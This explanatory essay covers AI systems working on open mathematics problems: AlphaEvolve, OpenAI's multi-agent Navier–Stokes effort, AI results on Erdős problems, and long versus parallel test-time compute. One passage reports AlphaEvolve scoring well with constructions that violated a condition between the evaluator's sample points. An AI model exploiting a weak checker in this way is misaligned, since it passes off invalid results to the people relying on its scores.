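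The agent gave no answer to four problems by design. Feng and colleagues regard reliability as the main bottleneck in using AI for research mathematics, because experts have little time to check proofs. They suspect that many mathematicians would accept a system that solves fewer problems if more of its answers were right.

### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve depends much less on the quality of any one answer. It looks for mathematical objects that a computer can score, such as a dense packing of shapes or a fast recipe for multiplying matrices. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe this procedure:

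1. A person supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that runs a program and scores the result.
2. AlphaEvolve picks some earlier programs from a database and puts them into a prompt.
3. A language model proposes changes to one of them.
4. The evaluator scores the new program.
5. Promising programs go into the database, and the cycle repeats.

The original system used two Gemini 2.0 models, a fast one that supplied many proposals and a stronger one that supplied fewer but better ones. The system could work even if most proposals were useless, as long as the evaluator identified the useful ones. No single model call had to produce a long argument.

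AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two four-by-four matrices, which are square tables of numbers. The method taught in schools takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices in seven, and applying it twice, first to blocks and then within them, handles the four-by-four case in 49. AlphaEvolve's method takes 48 and works for complex numbers, the first improvement in that setting in 56 years. Across more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction on about 75% and beat it on about 20%.

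In later work, the programs usually searched for a construction instead of containing one. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) gave each program a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far. One slow, compute-intensive call to a language model could then start a low-compute search through millions of candidates. Much of the exploration was therefore ordinary computing by programs the model had written.

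Georgiev and colleagues, including Terence Tao, tried this on 67 problems. One concerned Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction. In three-dimensional space over a finite field, where coordinates are remainders after division by a prime p, AlphaEvolve found a Kakeya set with at most p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 points. The construction works when p leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 4. For p = 5, the set has at most 53 of the 125 points. Deep Think proved the formula, and AlphaProof translated the proof into Lean. The improvement was small because the two largest terms were already known. In four dimensions, the proof involved elliptic curves and was too hard for AlphaProof, so people checked it by hand.

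Georgiev and colleagues also measured the effect of parallel work in AlphaEvolve, where search clearly produced the results. On a problem about functions that overlap with shifted copies of themselves, they varied the number of parallel threads from 2 to 20. With 20 threads the system beat the previous record much sooner but made more calls to the language model in total, so running fewer threads for longer cost less. The results were noisy, but they make sense for a search in which each improvement builds on the last. Parallel threads share their best constructions, but some will be working from constructions that another thread is about to surpass.

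More attempts could make up for a weaker model on that problem. A cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one, and many cheap runs beat the record for a few dollars. On a harder problem, however, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions.

The evaluator also limits what AlphaEvolve can do. When the evaluator tested a condition such as positivity only at sample points, AlphaEvolve could score well with an object that violated the condition between those points. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve worked best when the score rose smoothly as a construction improved, and they doubt that it is the right tool for problems that need a deep new insight. It would probably have struggled with Erdős's unit distance problem, which offers no such gradual improvement.

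### Sharing what the agents find

Proofs have no numerical score, so agents writing one together need another way to decide which partial results to keep. *Turing Agent* (2026) describes Danus, a system in which parallel workers share a graph of facts and an independent verifier reviews every entry. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) compares a single generator and verifier to one mathematician with a referee, and Danus to a group of junior students with an administrator and an outside expert.

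This is close to the checkpoint every 100 steps. A worker can build on an established fact without deriving it again, and one mistake doesn't necessarily ruin the other workers' results. But Danus uses a language model rather than Lean to review the facts, so a false one can get through and mislead every worker that builds on it.

In September 2026 OpenAI used communicating agents on a much larger scale to solve the Navier–Stokes problem.

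### The Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a moving fluid. For a fluid of constant density that does not compress, they are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, with ∇·u = 0.

Here u is the velocity at each point and time, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity (internal friction), and f is an outside force. The two terms on the left give the acceleration of a small piece of fluid as it moves. Setting ν to zero gives the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction.

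Mathematicians wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly must always keep moving smoothly. The alternative is a singularity, or blow-up, in which the speed grows without bound in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a prize of $1 million. The official version offers a choice of four statements to prove. Statement A is that smooth motion always continues in infinite space if there is no outside force, and statement B is the same claim for space that repeats periodically. Statements C and D are that some smooth starting motion and smooth force lead to a breakdown in each of those two settings.

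OpenAI's system proved C and D, and the company released the proof with a Lean version on 8 September. The proof settles the prize problem as the institute posed it, but it does not decide A or B, because a fluid that breaks down under an outside force might not do so without one.

Allowing a force doesn't make the problem easy, because the force must be smooth. One can write down any velocity that becomes infinite, choose a pressure, and define f as whatever balances the equation, but that force will usually become infinite or jagged too. The velocity has to blow up in such a way that the other terms cancel and leave a smooth force. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the fluid in its solution starts at rest and forms a vortex that spirals inwards, growing longer and thinner. The vortex speeds up as it shrinks, but its energy stays finite.

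### How 10,000 agents found the proof

OpenAI had been training a new internal model since 28 August. On 1 September, after hearing a rumour that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved, its researchers set groups of agents to work on all the open ones and a few other problems. The agents could run code, read a cached copy of the internet and message others in their group.

People divided up the work, giving A and B to some groups and C and D to others so that the system pursued both a proof and a disproof. They also assigned problems they expected to be easier, including whether the Euler equations can blow up without an outside force. After about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents showed that the equations can.

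After that success, OpenAI's researchers decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising target, moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution. They encouraged different groups of agents to try different approaches. After some time, they used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and put them into new prompts for the others. They switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model when it became available.

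The group that found the proof had received such pooled ideas and had about 10,000 agents running at once. It finished on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify the Lean version. The Navier–Stokes work used about 130 billion output tokens and 2.7 million messages. Across all the problems, the agents wrote about 300 billion tokens.

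The agents supplied the mathematics, according to OpenAI, but people ran the search at the highest level, where each branch was a large group of agents. People chose the easier problems, recognised the importance of the Euler result and decided when to pool ideas.

### What the token counts imply

Dividing 130 billion tokens equally among 10,000 agents gives 13 million each. Over 88 hours, that is 41 tokens a second, not far below the typical speed of 50. At 50 tokens a second, no chain of dependent steps could be longer than about 16 million tokens, or roughly 1/8,000 of the total, even if it passed from one agent to another.

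| | Euler, without a force | Navier–Stokes, with a smooth force |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Nearly 100 | About 10,000 |
| Elapsed time | About 50 hours | About 88 hours |
| Output tokens | Not disclosed; 0.9 billion if all wrote nonstop at 50 a second | About 130 billion |
| Longest possible dependent chain at 50 tokens a second | 9 million tokens | 16 million tokens |
| That chain as a share of all output | About 1/100 | About 1/8,000 |

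These figures are rough because the 88 hours run from the first launch and many agents joined later. If the Euler agents began at the launch and most of the 10,000 joined only after those agents had finished, the main effort lasted about 38 hours. Each agent would then have had to average 95 tokens a second, so the internal model may write faster than 50 tokens a second. At 95 tokens a second for the full 88 hours, the longest possible chain would be 30 million tokens, or about 1/4,300 of the total. At either speed, no single chain could have contained more than a tiny fraction of the text.

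But the agents also thought at length. Each produced an average of about 13 million tokens, roughly 16 times what a model writing 50 tokens a second produces in an Olympiad session. Each agent sent an average of 270 messages and produced about 48,000 tokens for every message, which is 16 minutes of writing at the same speed. Any explanation that credits the result to teamwork also has to account for each agent's ability to sustain long reasoning.

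The share of tokens also doesn't measure contribution to the proof, since most of the 130 billion may have gone into failed approaches, duplicated work and checks of ideas that the proof never used. Some of that effort would still have been necessary, because nobody knew in advance which approaches would fail. In its announcement, OpenAI doesn't say which agents contributed to the final proof, so the chain behind it could be any length up to the limit.

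OpenAI also does not report what one agent, or a hundred, would have achieved on Navier–Stokes in the same time or with the same budget. The Euler result suggests that a hundred agents can achieve a lot. The other 9,900 may have found ideas that a smaller group would have missed, or they may mainly have saved time, like the extra threads in AlphaEvolve, in which case a hundred agents would have reached the same result in a few months.

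The computing cost several million dollars, according to Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. At GPT-6 Astra's public price, 130 billion tokens would cost $6.5 million, or about $650 per agent.

### The strategy the agents inherited

The agents could build on the work of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain who had spent several years developing a way to produce singularities with an outside force. Martínez-Zoroa's 2021 doctoral dissertation, which Córdoba supervised, introduced methods that needed no computer. Most researchers in the area instead relied on computer simulations and then proved that the numerical errors were small enough.

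According to Quanta Magazine, the pair build an infinite sequence of layers, each a well-behaved solution of the equations, and combine them to produce a singularity. Each layer needs only a smooth force, but the combined force can lose its smoothness. By 2023 they had proved blow-up for the Euler equations with a rough force. In *Finite time blow-up for the hypodissipative Navier Stokes equations with a force* (2024), Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Zheng proved blow-up for a version of Navier–Stokes with weakened viscosity, again with a non-smooth force.

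The remaining task was to build a cascade whose combined force stayed smooth. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI's effort relied heavily on the pair's work. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, calls them the heroes of the story. Token counts therefore omit part of the reasoning behind the result, because that part took place over several years in Madrid.

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic but was collaborating privately, had started from the same ideas with far fewer resources. After using publicly available models for most of a year, they proved that solutions of the Euler equations can blow up under a smooth force. Willison's blog post *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) dates this breakthrough to 15 August. The two experts had not solved the full Navier–Stokes problem, but they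 had made substantial progress with the same strategy using a few AI tools rather than 10,000 agents.

### Whether the rumour was a hint

The rumour that prompted OpenAI's effort turned out to be about Buckmaster and Alpöge, and it exaggerated what they had done. Knowing that somebody has solved a problem can still make it easier for others, because it gives them a reason to keep spending on it and sometimes suggests where to look.

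In an experiment by Georgiev and colleagues, AlphaEvolve did much better after the researchers told it what result was possible. The task was to find small Nikodym sets in a plane over a finite field with q elements, where q is the square of a prime. In a Nikodym set, every point of the plane lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. Without a hint, AlphaEvolve could leave out only about q log q of the plane's q² points. Without telling it how to build one, the researchers then said that a set could leave out about q^(3/2) points, which is far more when q is large. AlphaEvolve immediately found sets that left out a constant fraction of that number, and eventually matched it.

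OpenAI's case differs because the rumour reached its researchers, who decided what to tell the agents. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, acknowledged that the rumour had prompted the effort, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*. So it affected the decision to spend millions of dollars on the problem.

Buckmaster and Bubeck disagree about whether it also pointed to a method. Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI focused on outside forces after learning of his work with Alpöge, Scientific American reports. Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem* quotes him as saying that "almost nobody" else was working on that approach. Bubeck denies that OpenAI used the pair's prompts or proofs. He said at a press briefing that the model had solved the Euler problem by completely different means, according to Scientific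 American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. The same article notes that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof did follow a method similar to the pair's.

Going by OpenAI's own account, the agents did not need a detailed hint. Statements C and D already allow an outside force, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published their strategy, and the agents could search a copy of the internet. The researchers also assigned A and B to other groups, which suggests that they had not settled on a disproof at the start. But they later moved agents and pooled ideas by hand, and anything they had heard by then could have affected those choices even if no prompt contained a mathematical hint.

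OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's unpublished work. It cannot rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models, though it considers this unlikely. Any such help would have come through the model's training, not through the prompts or anything the agents looked up.

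## The view that training, broad knowledge and choice of problem matter most

A third view is that a model's knowledge from training and the choice of problems explain more of the recent results than any arrangement of test-time compute. A single long run and 10,000 agents can use the same knowledge from training. A model trained on much of the mathematical literature can connect two fields even if few people know both well. If someone tries it on hundreds of open problems, it will solve the ones that needed only such a connection, whether it makes one long attempt or many short ones.

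People who hold this view can accept that the models also think at length. But mathematicians had 80 years to think about Erdős's unit distance problem, so lack of time can't be the only reason they missed the answer.

### What a human solver would have needed

Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing Erdős's problems, was one of the nine mathematicians who wrote the companion paper on the disproof. In his part of the paper by Alon and colleagues, he explains the long delay by listing four conditions that one good mathematician would have had to meet:

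1. spending significant time on the problem;
2. seriously trying to disprove the conjecture, although Erdős had often said he believed it;
3. expecting enough from other number fields to spend a long time exploring them;
4. knowing class field theory, the branch of number theory behind the infinite towers, well enough to see that existing results could finish the argument.

None of these four conditions is extraordinary alone, but if each held for one mathematician in ten, independently of the others, all four would hold for only one in 10,000. The real fraction may have been even smaller, since few people who work on discrete geometry also know class field theory.

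OpenAI met the first condition by including the problem in its collection. Wording the prompt so that a disproof counted as much as a proof helped with the second, and Arul Shankar notes that most of the model's recorded thoughts were about finding a counterexample. The fourth condition was met through training.

The third condition requires persistence, so the view overlaps with the case for long thinking. Jacob Tsimerman, who had given up on a similar approach, describes the many choices it involves: the size of the primes, the size of the window of points, whether to use large products, and how much splitting to insist on. Working through such choices with no sign of success takes patience. A model could do this in one long run, or in many runs if failed runs are acceptable.

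Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, puts more weight on how people use the models. He writes in the companion paper that the best autonomous AI mathematics up to May 2026 came from going through entire problem lists and solving some of them, whereas a human mathematician picks a few questions and tries to understand them deeply. He suggests that a well-known problem might have a short solution that everyone has missed because specialists settled on the wrong approach or the wrong belief about the answer, or because the solution needs ideas from a field they don't know. Both reasons apply to the unit distance problem.

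The problem was well known, though. Noga Alon believes that every mathematician working in combinatorial geometry had thought about it. A month before OpenAI's announcement, Bloom had put it on a list of the top ten Erdős problems, in response to people who had concluded from earlier AI successes that all of Erdős's problems were trivial. But people had neglected trying to disprove it. A model can find the problem by going through a list, but it still has to choose to attempt a disproof and persist with it.

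### Gowers's measure of difficulty

In the same paper, Timothy Gowers proposes a rough measure of how hard a proof is to find. Imagine giving an expert a series of hints, written as briefly as possible in bits (0s and 1s). Let k be the number of bits the expert needs, and t the time needed to complete the proof from those hints. An expert without the hints could try every sequence of k bits, and there are 2^k of them. The difficulty is then something like

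2^k + t.

Suppose that a proof needs a 10-bit hint and that a model can finish it in three hours once it has the right hint. There are 2^10 = 1,024 possible hints. If 1,024 copies of the model each try a different one, one of them will finish the proof in three hours, provided that a verifier can pick it out from the 1,023 failures. A single copy that spent three hours on each hint could take 128 days. So a system can search for the hint in parallel, but finishing the proof from the hint is closer to serial work. Adding more than 1,024 copies won't shorten those three hours unless that work also splits into independent parts.

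Gowers acknowledges that the sum leaves out the time spent following wrong hints. In this example, that time accounts for nearly all the computing. At 50 tokens a second and GPT-6 Astra's public price, each three-hour run costs $27, so all 1,024 cost about $28,000. A 20-bit hint would require a million runs, costing $28 million. Feedback along the way can make the search far cheaper. If the ten bits are separate yes-or-no choices, and a checker can tell whether each one is right as it is made, 20 trials are enough. The unit distance problem offered little feedback of this kind, because replacing one fixed number field with another gave no improvement.

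Training affects k, because the length of a hint depends on how surprising it is to the solver. "Look for a counterexample" is worth one bit to someone who considers proof and disproof equally likely. Gowers counts it as more than that here, since most experts believed the conjecture, and he had thought about the problem a little without ever considering disproving it. By the standard formula from information theory, the hint would be worth 4.3 bits to an expert who gave a counterexample a 5% chance. Each bit that training removes halves the number of trials. One copy of a model whose judgement removes three bits can therefore do the work of eight copies of another model, which is probably the best argument for the third view.

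Gowers sketches the hints that might have led an expert to the disproof. The first is to look for a counterexample, and the second is to generalize the best known construction. Will Sawin suggested a third, which is to try number fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes bounded in size. He thought this would have helped a great deal but probably wouldn't have reduced the rest to an exercise. Gowers suspects the whole sequence is fairly short, and shorter than the one for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution of a related Erdős problem, on how few different distances n points can determine. He calls this wild speculation, and he doesn't count the bits for either proof.

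GPT-5.5's two routes to the disproof both fit the measure well. Understanding AI reports that Xiao Ma gave the model a small hint, which supplied the missing bits. In the route Noam Brown describes, the system uses extra scaffolding and compute to search for them. OpenAI's stronger internal model needs no hint. Better training may have made it more likely to produce the right idea, or a large compute budget may have let it search through more ideas within its own reasoning. OpenAI has not published a comparison that would separate these two explanations.

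### The record on Erdős's problems

Bloom's website, erdosproblems.com, which he started in 2023, provides the longest public record of AI systems working on open problems. Its label "open" can mislead. As Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, it means roughly that at least one professional mathematician has searched for a published solution without finding one. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found existing solutions to ten of these problems. Scientific American reports that over the following months AI tools helped move about 100 problems to the "solved" column, mostly by searching the literature.

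Finding a solution that was actually new took longer. On Christmas morning 2025 Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted an AI proof for Problem 333 that he and his friend Liam Price believed to be the first autonomous solution of an Erdős problem. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question himself in 1977, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. By 4 January the pair had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728, about when certain numbers divide others, and this time nobody could find an earlier solution. But Barreto stresses that the argument closely follows previous human work.

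Other results were less novel than they first seemed. Terence Tao, of the University of California, Los Angeles, called GPT-5.2 Pro's solution of Problem 281 "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of an AI solving an open problem, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*. Feng and colleagues later listed it among the results that existing literature had already made redundant, although Tao had judged the model's proof rather different from earlier ones. Problem 397 was a variant of a question from China's 2012 selection test for the Mathematical Olympiad.

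Feng and colleagues also give an unusually full account of failures, from the week in December 2025 when Google DeepMind ran its Aletheia agent on 700 problems:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers that Aletheia's own verifier passed | 212 |
| Answers that people could clearly mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct answers | 63 |
| Correct answers to the question Erdős meant | 13 |
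| Apparently new solutions, including three partial ones | 5 |

Of the 63 correct answers, 50 solved a misread or misstated version of the problem, often a trivial one. The count of new solutions was nine before the team finished searching the literature, and Quanta Magazine later reported four. Feng and colleagues think that the right expert could easily have solved any of the problems they settled, and that these had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult.

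They also warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces an argument from its training data without identifying the source. They checked Aletheia's reasoning logs for signs of copying, but the logs don't record what the model absorbed in training. Checking a proof in Lean doesn't detect copying either, because a copied proof is as valid as an original one. Where such copying happens, the idea came from training rather than from long thinking or search.

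A more interesting result came in spring 2026. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) describes how Price, who is not a professional mathematician, gave GPT-5.4 Pro only the statement of Problem 1196. The problem concerns primitive sets, which are collections of whole numbers in which none divides another. Nature reports that people who had worked on it had begun by restating it in terms of probability, but the model solved it in its original form. Litt called the result "reasonably interesting", unlike earlier AI solutions of Erdős problems. It also fits his suggestion that specialists can all get stuck on the same approach.

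Bloom has since revised his view. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom introduce a benchmark of unsolved Erdős problems and say that many of the problems AI had solved were obscure and needed only straightforward changes to known techniques. They make an exception for three, the unit distance problem and Problems 146 and 183, which were famous in their fields and the subject of many papers. By August 2026 the website listed 565 solved problems and 652 open ones.

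### A test of simpler agents

In May 2026 Google DeepMind tested more directly whether it matters how computing is arranged. Its AlphaProof Nexus system attempted 353 Erdős statements that volunteers and researchers had written in Lean, and it proved or disproved nine. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the nine statements cover only seven problems, and that the system unambiguously settled four of them.

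The full system combined a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with AlphaProof and an evolving population of partial proofs that other agents ranked. The researchers then tried a much simpler version on the nine solved statements, in which independent copies of Gemini wrote proofs and tried again after Lean reported errors. This version could also prove all nine, though at greater cost on the hardest, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems*. The researchers attribute this to the rapid improvement of language models and feedback from Lean.

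That is good evidence that an elaborate scaffold becomes less necessary as the model improves. It is weaker evidence that arrangement doesn't matter, because the simple version still used repeated attempts and a strict checker. The researchers chose the nine statements because the full system had solved them, so the test couldn't identify any that only the simple version could solve.

### The missing failures

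Most developers don't publish figures like Aletheia's. In a January post, Tao (2026) warned that people and companies have little reason to report that their model made no progress on a problem, and that reports of failure spread less widely than reports of success. He praised a database by Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven that records both, and estimated from it that AI tools solved 1% or 2% of the Erdős problems people tried. With more than 600 problems open, that rate still gives a respectable number of solutions, mostly to the easier problems.

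Tao also noticed that the more independently an AI had worked, the simpler its solution tended to be. In The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem*, he attributes this partly to selection, because autonomous systems are cheap to run on hundreds of obscure problems, many of which have easy solutions. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, his essay for the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao (2026) adds that developers often don't report the number of attempts, the amount of human help, the computing power used or how much of the solution was already in the literature.

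These omissions can greatly change the apparent cost of a result. On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published solutions to ten problems with no progress on the main result for at least a decade, and said each had cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) noted that the company did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. If it solved one in every hundred problems it tried, each solution cost closer to $200,000. OpenAI did give a total for its much larger release in October, which settled 372 of about 4,000 problems, but it published no data on which ones the model had failed to solve, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems*.

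The success rate depends heavily on the problems. Tao's essay reports the second round of First Proof, in which four AI systems, using models publicly available in late May 2026, attempted ten new questions. For seven of the ten, at least one system earned a passing grade. In the same month, AlphaProof Nexus settled 2.5% of its Erdős statements. The two tests differ in other ways, since Nexus had to write its proofs in Lean and First Proof counted the best of four systems. But the First Proof questions, unlike the Erdős problems, were known to have fairly short proofs.

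Rybin puts GPT-5.5 Pro's chance of solving a minor open problem in one attempt at 0.4%. That could mean the model can reliably solve 0.4% of such problems and none of the others, or that it has a 0.4% chance on each. On the 652 problems open in August, a single pass would yield two or three solutions either way. But if the model made 250 attempts at each problem, the first interpretation would still give two or three solutions, while the second would give about 410. Success would depend almost entirely on the choice of problem under the first interpretation, whereas under the second, anyone with a good verifier could solve most of the list through repeated attempts. Rybin thinks the first is closer to the truth but that settling the matter needs more experiments.

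### Proofs that knowledge and selection don't explain

Broad knowledge is not enough to produce a long proof. GPT-4o had also trained on a great deal of mathematics, yet it failed most of the 2024 AIME problems. Much of the theory behind the unit distance disproof had been in print for decades, but the model still had to see that it applied, find settings that worked together and show that the gains outweighed the losses. Shankar saw in the chain of thought that the model went quickly through ideas from many parts of mathematics, then worked methodically once it reached the crucial one. Broad knowledge explains the quick survey better than it explains the methodical work.

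In May 2026 one could also reasonably suspect that AI had a special advantage in finding counterexamples. Gowers misheard the news at first and thought the model had proved Erdős's conjecture. He was relieved to learn that it had found a counterexample, because he could imagine a computer doing that without deep insight, by trying many things and getting lucky. He didn't claim that this had happened, and he expected AI to solve many problems where its success would be harder to explain away.

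Later results confirmed that expectation. Scientific American reports that an OpenAI model proved, rather than refuted, a 50-year-old conjecture. The model was prompted to spend at least eight hours on the problem, to delegate to as many as 64 parallel agents, and not to dismiss the problem because it was unsolved. Then in October OpenAI released its proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis and a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns the limits of approximate solutions to hard computing problems.

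The quasi-Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which govern how the prime numbers are distributed. The full Riemann hypothesis rules out zeros with a real part above 1/2. Alex Kontorovich explains, in a comment quoted by thezvi in *New Math from OpenAI*, that mathematicians had excluded zeros only from a region that grew thinner higher up the complex plane, while OpenAI's proof excludes them from an entire strip. Trying many constructions until one works can't prove such a statement, because the argument has to cover every possible zero. This also applies to Levent Alpöge's proof of the full hypothesis in November.

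Neglect doesn't explain these results well either. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had been working towards the Unique Games Conjecture for as long as her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, had known her. According to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, Gowers found that GPT-5.6 Pro twice solved, on the first attempt, problems he had spent considerable time on.

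The new proofs may still consist largely of known ideas in new combinations. Adamczewski and Bloom caution that experts can take a long time to tell a significant new idea from a repackaged one, and that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change in existing methods. But the lists of famous problems were public throughout 2026. In January people using the best available models could solve Problem 728, and by November one of them had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The problems hadn't become easier, so the difference must have come from better models, more or better-used computing, or the people working with the models.

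## Does a long run beat many short ones for the same computing?

The three views imply different results when a fixed amount of computing is divided into many short runs instead of going into one long one. If success comes mainly from sustained thought, dividing the computing should lower the success rate on hard problems. If it comes mainly from search and checking, dividing the computing should do little harm and may help, provided that something can recognise a correct answer. If it comes mainly from training, the choice of model should matter more than how the computing is divided.

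### What independent attempts can achieve

Let p be the chance that one attempt solves a problem. The attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has a 1% chance (p) of solving a problem on each attempt, it needs 69 attempts for an even chance of solving it at least once and 230 for a 90% chance. When p is small, an even chance takes roughly 0.7/p attempts, so a problem that a model solves one time in a million needs about 700,000.

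The formula also gives a break-even point for dividing a budget. If one run that uses the whole budget succeeds half the time, two runs of half the length do equally well when each succeeds 29% of the time, because both then fail with probability 0.71 × 0.71, or about 0.5.

| Division of the budget | Success rate each run needs to match one full-length run at 50% |
|---|---|
| 2 runs of half the length | 29% |
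| 4 runs of a quarter | 16% |
| 10 runs of a tenth | 6.7% |
| 100 runs of a hundredth | 0.7% |

As a rough rule, splitting the computing budget into shorter runs helps unless it reduces each run's chance of success by a larger proportion than its length. If a proof takes 200,000 tokens of work in which each step depends on earlier ones, no number of 100,000-token runs will produce it. But if success depends on a lucky idea that comes early or not at all, a short run is almost as likely to succeed as a long one.

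All of this assumes a perfect verifier. *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (2025) argues that the advantage of methods with a verifier over methods without one grows with the computing budget, with supporting tests on models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. Without a verifier, the usual method is to take the most common answer, which works only if the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. In an example from Stanford CS224R lecture slides (2026), this kind of voting raised the score of Minerva, an older Google model, from 33.6% to 50.3% on a set of school competition problems, but the gains stopped before 100 samples.

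A model can also judge the answers itself, but it may reject correct ones. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the model Qwen3-Next by having it write three answers to each of 60 competition problems and then pick one. At least one of the three was correct on 38 problems, but the model picked a correct answer on only 30, compared with the 31 it solved with a single attempt.

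### OpenAI's curve for the unit distance problem

After outside mathematicians had checked the disproof of Erdős's conjecture, OpenAI published a chart of how often its models could solve the problem "with varying amounts of test-time compute". At the largest budget, the success rate was about half. Rybin takes the horizontal axis to be the number of tokens in one chain of thought. He added a curve for independent sampling and found that longer reasoning raised the success rate faster than sampling did. On his reading, a long run beats many short ones on this famous open problem.

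OpenAI did not say in its announcement whether the axis measures the length of one run or the total computing across several runs. The phrase "test-time compute" could mean either, since people at the company use it broadly. For example, the abstract of Noam Brown's talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* lists longer chains of thought, scaffolds and multi-agent methods as ways of using more test-time compute. Understanding AI describes the largest setting as the maximum token budget, which is also ambiguous.

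Under either reading of the chart, Rybin's comparison is good evidence against blind repetition, but it is much weaker evidence for a single unbroken chain of reasoning. Doubling the number of independent attempts can never more than double the success rate, because some of the new attempts succeed when an earlier one already has. A curve that rises faster than this can't come from repetition alone. If the axis shows the length of one run, longer thought is the natural explanation. If it shows total computing, the system may have run several copies and merged their ideas, which is how hard problems get solved according to the rival view.

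His comparison also depends on the length of the runs being repeated. Repeating a very short run does little good if such a run has almost no chance of success. A fair comparison uses whichever length gives the best odds for the same total computing. Suppose half-length runs solved the problem 40% of the time. At least one of two such runs would then succeed 64% of the time, well above the rate for one full-length run, even though the success rate was still rising with run length.

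The shape of such a curve doesn't reveal much by itself either. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* points out that brute-force sampling also produces roughly straight lines on a logarithmic computing scale, much like those in OpenAI's charts for o1. In his thesis, *Systems and Methods for Improving Large Language Models with Increased Inference Compute*, Bradley Brown (2025) reports that the share of problems solved by at least one sample often follows this pattern over a ten-thousandfold increase in samples. A benchmark can produce such a line because its problems vary widely in difficulty and so take different numbers of attempts to solve. On a single problem with a small fixed chance p of success per attempt, the chance of at least one success rises from 20% to 80% with only about seven times as many independent attempts.

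### Problems that short runs cannot solve

Liu and colleagues call a problem parallel if a network of simple logic gates can solve it within certain limits on depth and width. The number of layers must grow very slowly with the problem's size, no faster than some power of its logarithm, and the width must grow no faster than some power of the size. They call any other problem inherently serial. A shallow network might still solve such a problem, but only if it is exponentially wide.

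Their standard example is Rule 110, which takes a row of cells, each on or off, and computes the next row from eight fixed rules about a cell and its two neighbours. Working out a cell in the thousandth row seems to require going through the earlier rows. This argument assumes that some problems solvable in a reasonable number of steps are not parallel, which most complexity theorists believe but Liu and colleagues do not prove. They also allow that a parallel method may get close enough to the answer for practical purposes, but that helps little in a proof, where each step must be correct.

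In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) study a simple puzzle that can be pictured as two unconnected railway lines with 100 stations each. The station names are in random order, so they give no clue to the route. You start at one end of a line and are given the names of two other stations, the far end of your line and one end of the other line. You have to say which is which, and all you can do is look up a station and read off its neighbours.

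Following the line from the start takes 99 look-ups and always gives the right answer. With 49 look-ups, no strategy does better than tossing a coin. Each line has 99 gaps between consecutive stations, and each gap is paired with the gap at the same position on the other line. A look-up touches at most two of these 99 positions, so 49 look-ups touch at most 98 and leave at least one untouched on both lines. Crossing the two lines over at that position would reverse the right answer without changing any look-up result. Because the names are random, both layouts are equally likely.

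A thousand independent runs of 49 look-ups therefore give a thousand guesses that are each right half the time, and a majority vote among them is also right only half the time. Together they use 49,000 look-ups, while a single run needs 99 to solve it. Pass@k can also be badly misleading on this puzzle. At least one of ten such guesses is right 99.9% of the time, so the system would get a nearly perfect pass@10 without having learned anything about the answer.

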